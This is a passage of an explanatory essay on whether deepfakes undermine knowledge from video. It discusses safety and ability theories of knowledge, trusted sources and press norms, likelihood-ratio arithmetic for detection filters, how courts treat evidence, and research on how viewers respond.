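John Greco, whose theory Matthews offers as an alternative, treats an ability as relative to an environment. A footballer who reliably scores penalties in decent weather may miss them in a monsoon. Similarly, Derek has the ability to read scans only if the beliefs he forms from them are true "almost always" in his actual surroundings and in similar possible ones. When nearly every scan in the batch is fake, he lacks this ability and so doesn't know. One altered scan or an occasional deepfake on the internet doesn't take the ability away.

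This is a more believable verdict on online video as it was in 2023, but it won't hold if convincing fakes become common enough. The lottery is a problem here too, because the ticket holder's belief that she will lose is also almost always true. Greco therefore needs some other reason to deny that she knows she will lose. Matthews raises this difficulty for a probabilistic version of Pritchard's theory but not for Greco's.

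The other alternative concerns viewers' character. Matthews recommends what he calls a well-trained digital sensibility, which extends Miranda Fricker's idea that a good listener is sensitive to how trustworthy a speaker is. A viewer develops it by persistently checking facts and accepting that she may be wrong, until she has enough experience to see at once which content deserves trust. This should help with poor fakes and dubious websites. By assumption, though, Casey can't tell a deepfake from a genuine video by watching it, so even with this sensibility she would need clues from elsewhere.

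### Perhaps Henry does know

Not everyone agrees that Henry lacks knowledge. Ernest Sosa has argued that a person in a case with the same structure does know. Henry sees a real barn, in good light and with good eyes, and nothing goes wrong. Similarly, an archer who hits the target deserves credit even if a gust of wind could easily have spoiled the shot. According to Cardiff University, several studies have also found that non-specialists are more inclined than epistemologists to say that people in Henry's position know.

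Matthews expects people to be less willing to say that someone knows in deepfake cases than in fake-barn cases. Readers of a fictional case add details of their own, and they have less to add when the technology is real. They can also dismiss a landscape of fake barns as far-fetched, but they can't dismiss deepfakes that way. These are reasonable guesses, but Matthews reports no study of how people respond to the deepfake cases, and Casey's story is about as contrived as Henry's.

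If Henry does know, then an unsuspecting viewer who believes a genuine video probably knows too, however many fakes she might have watched instead. Deepfakes would then do less damage to warrant than Fallis fears. But many viewers, unlike Henry, have been told about the fakes. If Henry were told about the façades, he would have a reason to doubt what he saw and would need more than a glance from the road to know it was a barn. So even someone who denies that knowledge requires safety could hold that viewers who have heard of deepfakes lose knowledge, because they have a reason for doubt that they can't answer.

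### Unsafe beliefs from informative videos

A signal can carry as much information as before and still fail Pritchard's test. Suppose that the hacker in Derek's case chose which scan to leave alone without regard to who had cancer. Only an unaltered scan can look clean, so clean-looking scans become rarer in the same proportion among patients with and without tumours. If a clean-looking scan was 20 times as probable for a patient without a tumour, it still is, so the likelihood ratio hasn't changed. Yet on Pritchard's theory, Derek doesn't know that his patient has no tumour, because he could easily have picked up another scan and believed in a tumour that wasn't there.

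That mistake would have been about a different patient, but Pritchard counts it because Derek would have made it on the same basis. On a narrower definition, safety would depend only on whether Derek's belief that this patient has no tumour could easily have been false. The hacker adds tumours and never removes them, so the belief may well be safe on that definition.

The bribe video can fail even the narrower test. Its original ratio of 200 reflects how much more often such videos turn up for guilty politicians in general than for innocent ones. Suppose that this politician almost refused the money, and that a rival had a deepfake ready to release if no genuine video appeared. A viewer who doesn't know this still has evidence with a ratio of 200, which makes the bribe 91% probable. But her belief is unsafe, because she could easily have watched the deepfake and believed in a bribe that never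 happened.

A belief can also be safe when the evidence for it is weak. When fakes are easy to make, the likelihood ratio is only 10, but this politician may be so obscure that nobody would have bothered to fake a video of him. A viewer who believes the genuine video then has a safe belief, although on her evidence the bribe is only 34% probable and she shouldn't believe it happened. A drop in the likelihood ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that viewers have lost knowledge. If knowledge requires safety, it also depends on which fakes could easily have reached them.

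## Can trusted sources and social rules protect video evidence?

The viewer of the bribe video usually knows where she saw it, which the discussion so far has left out. Harris (2021) argues in *Video on demand* that a video's force as evidence depends on its source as well as on what it shows. People may doubt a lifelike video from a dubious source and believe a much less lifelike one from a source they trust. Harris thinks deepfakes are unlikely to change this, and that people who trust the right sources can therefore avoid most of the harm.

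According to Cavedon-Taylor, Harris concedes that deepfakes may reduce the value of "bare" footage, which no source vouches for. Harris's reply is therefore compatible with Fallis's formula. If R is the bribe video's appearance on a careful broadcaster's evening news, rather than just anywhere, the likelihood ratio can stay high even if fakes are common elsewhere, because an innocent politician is very unlikely to be shown there taking a bribe. Harris and Fallis disagree mainly about how often people have to rely on bare footage.

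In Psyche, Harris compares people who learn about the world from videos to a man in another of Stroud's examples, who wakes up locked in a room full of televisions. The man can't tell whether the screens show real events, even if they all agree. Comparing videos may not help other people much either, because AI could produce any number of consistent videos of something that never happened. Descartes answered a similar doubt about his senses by arguing that a perfect God would not deceive him systematically. Harris wants trusted sources to provide the assurance about videos that Descartes got from God about his senses.

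People have to choose which sources to trust, and they often choose badly. Some refused to believe the footage of the 1969 Moon landing, although widely trusted broadcasters showed it. Others trust a source so much that they overlook obvious signs of manipulation. Harris rightly replies that misplaced trust is much older than deepfakes, but deepfakes give dishonest sources more convincing material.

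Hackers can also take over a trusted source. In July 2020, hackers used the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent people to promote a bitcoin scam. Harris answers that getting a deepfake onto such an account is harder than making one, and that better security could make it harder still. He thinks the new burden falls mostly on the sources, which have to decide what they can responsibly show.

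A deepfake can leave associations even in people who don't believe it, so trusting good sources doesn't protect against them. Harris treats these associations as a separate harm. Viewers of a pornographic deepfake of a politician may know it is fake and still come to associate her with sex, which can damage her career. Harris suggests that these associations may be what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls aliefs, automatic responses that need not match a person's beliefs. Cavedon-Taylor reports that Marco Viola and Cristina Voto expect such images to lose much of their power as people get used to deepfakes, though this may take a long time. The harm falls mainly on the people depicted, so it neither supports nor weakens Fallis's claim about knowledge.

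### Old fakes and the rules against them

Harris treats the source as one of two things that give a video its force as evidence. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that viewers have always depended on other people, even when it seemed that no one had to vouch for a recording.

On a common view, photographs differ from drawings because a viewer doesn't have to trust the photographer. A photograph can show a face in the background that the photographer never noticed. Rini extends this view to video, so she expects deepfakes to make video more like testimony. Habgood-Coote thinks she overlooks another way of depending on people. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it to have done their jobs properly, even though she isn't taking any particular person's word for the temperature. He takes this idea from the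 philosopher Sandy Goldberg. Someone who watches a news report similarly relies on a group of people to follow rules about filming, editing and presenting footage.

People who use deepfakes to deceive break these rules, but so do people who slow a video down to make a speaker seem drunk or present old footage as new. Habgood-Coote accepts that deepfakes make beliefs based on video less secure, but he denies that this is a change of kind and points out that Fallis's argument only shows a change of degree. This is a fair reading of Fallis, but a change of degree can be large. In the bribe example, it made a very probable bribe improbable.

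Habgood-Coote also argues that deepfakes have many precedents:

- Early landscape photographers often combined separate negatives of the land and the sky, because it was hard to expose both properly in one picture.
- After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert made montages of its supporters' crimes by putting their heads on actors' bodies. He sold them as genuine photographs, with dates and names.
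- During the Spanish-American War of 1898, film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles.

People worried about faked photographs in the 19th century. After the 1869 trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs that he claimed showed spirits, the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?"

American newspapers kept routinely altering pictures for decades. According to the historian Andie Tucher, whose work Habgood-Coote uses, this changed when press photographers began defining their profession by its commitment to the truth and using "faker" as an insult. Doctored photographs became less common after the 1930s. Cameras had improved, but the profession's rules had also changed.

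Habgood-Coote concludes that anyone who thinks deepfakes make video useless as a source of knowledge must say the same about photographs in general, because photographs have been faked so widely. This doesn't quite follow, because someone could hold that readers learned little from newspaper photographs in the 1890s and much more once standards had improved. On that view, people could lose most of what they learn from video for a generation before new rules restored it. The press also had an advantage that the internet lacks, since a newspaper has a reputation to protect and can dismiss a photographer who cheats.

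### Videos from strangers

Suppose a waiter films the politician taking the money and posts the video from a new account with no followers. Harris would call the video limited evidence, however realistic it looked, unless a more reputable source supported it. Habgood-Coote's professional rules don't help much either, because viewers don't know whether the waiter followed them.

The waiter could take his video to a newspaper, which could check where he worked, ask for the original file and look for other witnesses. If it then published the video, its readers would have much better evidence than the waiter's followers would have had. But the newspaper has to be willing to do this work, and Cavedon-Taylor notes that under Harris's solution, news organisations may use less outside material. Some honest witnesses would then have nobody to vouch for them, and the public would not see what they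 had filmed.

Harris (2024), in *AI or Your Lying Eyes*, explains why this would be a loss. Phones and social media let ordinary people see for themselves many things they once had to take on somebody's word. If viewers need a newspaper to tell them whether to believe the waiter's video, they may still learn about the bribe, but only by trusting the newspaper. Habgood-Coote acknowledges that, from Rini's point of view, anyone who ranks videos by their sources has conceded that deepfakes changed the status of video. He suggests that this might not be a disaster, because people can check sources against one another without treating any of them as the final authority.

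### How a filter restores information

Fallis concludes *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* by considering what his analysis implies for remedies. If the problem is a low likelihood ratio, a remedy has to make fakes rarer or help people tell them apart from genuine videos.

Punishment could make fakes rarer. Before the 2024 American election, a political consultant arranged robocalls in which a fake Biden voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) report in *Deepest Fakes* that he faced criminal charges and a large fine. But they add that the First Amendment limits what American legislators can ban, partly because the same technology has good uses, such as letting people who have lost their voices to cancer sound like themselves again.

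A filter could help with the fakes that remain. Suppose 500 of 10,000 politicians like the one in the bribe example take bribes. When fakes are easy to make, genuine videos of 100 guilty politicians and fake videos of 190 innocent ones appear. If a platform's filter stops 90% of the fakes and mistakenly stops 5% of the genuine videos, it lets through 95 genuine videos and 19 fakes. The likelihood ratio for a video that passes is (0.2 × 0.95)/(0.02 × 0.1) = 95, and the probability that the politician shown took a bribe rises from 0.34 to 0.83.

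| What the filter stops | Genuine videos that pass | Fakes that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a bribe, given a video that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 190 | 10 | 0.34 |
| 90% of fakes, 5% of genuine videos | 95 | 19 | 95 | 0.83 |
| 50% of fakes, 5% of genuine videos | 95 | 95 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 50% of fakes, 50% of genuine videos | 50 | 95 | 10 | 0.34 |

The ratio depends mostly on how many fakes get through the filter. Letting every genuine video through would raise it only from 95 to 100, while stopping 99% of the fakes would raise it to 950.

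In Northeastern Global News' *How one philosopher is thinking about the problem of deepfakes*, Fallis predicts "a continual arms race" between people who make deepfakes and people who build detectors. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, note that forgers could use a detector's own AI to evade it. Harris adds that a detector can at best recognise fakes with flaws like those in its training data, so it may be useless against newer fakes.

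An outdated filter can also mislead people. If it now stops only half the fakes but viewers think it still stops 90%, they will be 83% confident of a bribe when they should be 50% confident. Harris cites research in which people found false stories without warnings more believable when other stories carried warnings. A detector that looks only for deepfakes might similarly make a genuine video with a false caption seem more credible.

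False alarms are a bigger problem when nearly all videos are genuine. If 1% of a million uploaded videos are fakes, the filter in the second row of the table will stop 9,000 fakes and 49,500 genuine videos, so about 85% of the videos it stops will be genuine. Harris fears that mistakes like these would lead people to distrust real footage. Detectors are most useful when they find flaws that people can't see, but then a viewer has to trust the software more than her own eyes. If she won't, she can still treat a warning as a reason to look again.

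Fallis thinks it more likely that detectors will run in the background and alert people to deepfakes than that everyone will become an expert in detection. He also advises viewers to ask who supplied a video and whether its content is plausible, which is similar to Harris's advice.

### When nobody can tell

Diamantis and colleagues describe "deepest fakes", which would cost nothing to make and match genuine recordings in every respect, so no filter that examines only the video would work against them. They ask how courts would cope with such fakes, because courts already deal with evidence that is easy to falsify.

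The side that offers a recording in an American federal court must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the recording is what that side claims. Its appearance alone is not normally enough. A witness might testify, for example, that she was in the room and that the video accurately shows what happened. The other side can question her and present its own evidence.

Diamantis and colleagues argue that courts would find deepest fakes no harder to handle than false testimony or doctored photographs were a century ago. In their view, the main safeguard is still a process in which each side tests the other's evidence and jurors learn about its context. They expect jurors to get better at judging recordings, and think deepfakes may even benefit people by teaching them to rely on their own judgement.

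The bribe example shows how context can help. Suppose the politician's bank records show an unexplained deposit on the day of the alleged bribe, and such a deposit is ten times as likely if he took the money. If the deposit and the video are independent evidence, their likelihood ratios multiply to 100, and the probability of the bribe is 0.84. The video still contributes a ratio of 10, although it would not have been convincing without the deposit.

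Diamantis and colleagues believe that a solution for courtrooms could also work elsewhere, but this is harder to accept. A court can order witnesses to appear, punish them for lying and give the accused time to reply. It also has rules about who wins if the evidence is inconclusive. A voter who sees the bribe video on her phone two days before an election has none of these protections, and she may not know who posted it.

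### How viewers respond

Ordinary viewers are not good at telling deepfakes from genuine videos. In a London School of Economics dissertation on deepfakes and content warnings, 163 people watched 16 videos, half of them deepfakes, and classified about 60% correctly. They tended to call videos real. Warnings on four of the deepfakes didn't make the participants who saw them more accurate. The study is small, and better fakes would presumably produce worse results. Even if a viewer were right 60% of the time about both fakes and genuine videos, their judgement that the bribe video was genuine would raise its likelihood ratio only from 10 to 15, and the probability of a bribe from 0.34 to 0.44. If viewers do no better than chance, as in some of the research that *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* reviews, their judgement adds no information.

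Concern about deepfakes has centred mainly on deception, according to *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, a study of tweets about deepfakes in the war in Ukraine. But people also doubt things that are real. Diamantis and colleagues mention that Trump falsely claimed in 2024 that photographs of a huge crowd at one of Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. In Britain that year, some people accused a real parliamentary candidate of being an AI creation.

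Experiments give some support to the idea that deepfakes cause distrust. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes one in which researchers measured people's trust in news on social media before and after they watched videos. People who were unsure whether a deepfake was real trusted such news less afterwards than people who weren't, even after the researchers accounted for earlier trust. But the researchers didn't decide who would be unsure, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result. Trusting news on social media less may also be sensible, as Good Authority acknowledges, and it isn't the same as rejecting a particular genuine video.

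Harris cites more direct evidence from a 2021 study by John Ternovski and colleagues, in which warnings about deepfakes made people less willing to believe genuine videos. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect the public with such warnings. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* points out that uncertainty can also make people more inclined to believe what suits them, which could produce the kind of partisan split that Rini imagines.

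### From doubt to cynicism

In *Deepfakes, Intellectual Cynics, and the Cultivation of Digital Sensibility*, Matthews worries that this kind of doubt could become a habit. He draws on Samantha Vice's account of moral cynics, who habitually distrust other people's motives, to describe intellectual cynics, who habitually distrust a source of knowledge. He mainly has in mind distrust of videos on social media and similar sites, not those from established broadcasters.

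Matthews finds some cynical attitudes acceptable. Someone may have good reason to doubt a company's promises about safety, as long as she would change her mind if the evidence changed. Cynicism becomes a problem when it becomes a character trait. The cynic then assumes that any online video may well be fake and stops considering its merits, so she misses evidence that might have shown her she was too suspicious.

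The last row of the table shows the problem with indiscriminate suspicion. A viewer who rejects half of all bribe videos at random will believe fewer fakes, but she will also reject 50 genuine videos. The videos she accepts will be no more reliable than before, because the likelihood ratio is still 10. She would do better to get better at telling genuine videos from fakes.

Matthews hopes a trained digital sensibility will achieve this. A viewer with this skill notices when a video's claims don't fit what she knows, or when a website doesn't follow the usual standards of publishing. Matthews expects people to need help. He wants those who know more about technology to point out suspect content so that others can learn from them, and friends to tell each other when they are being too gullible or too suspicious. Platforms and news organisations would also have to label deepfakes and correct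 false information.

Many of the clues that Matthews mentions concern a video's source and setting, so they could still help when the video itself looks perfect. But they favour established media, and a well-trained viewer might distrust the waiter with a new account and a shaky recording. Matthews also offers no evidence that people can learn this skill without becoming more suspicious of everything. Since warnings can reduce belief in genuine videos, anyone who tests such training should count how many genuine videos people still accept, as well as how many fakes they reject.
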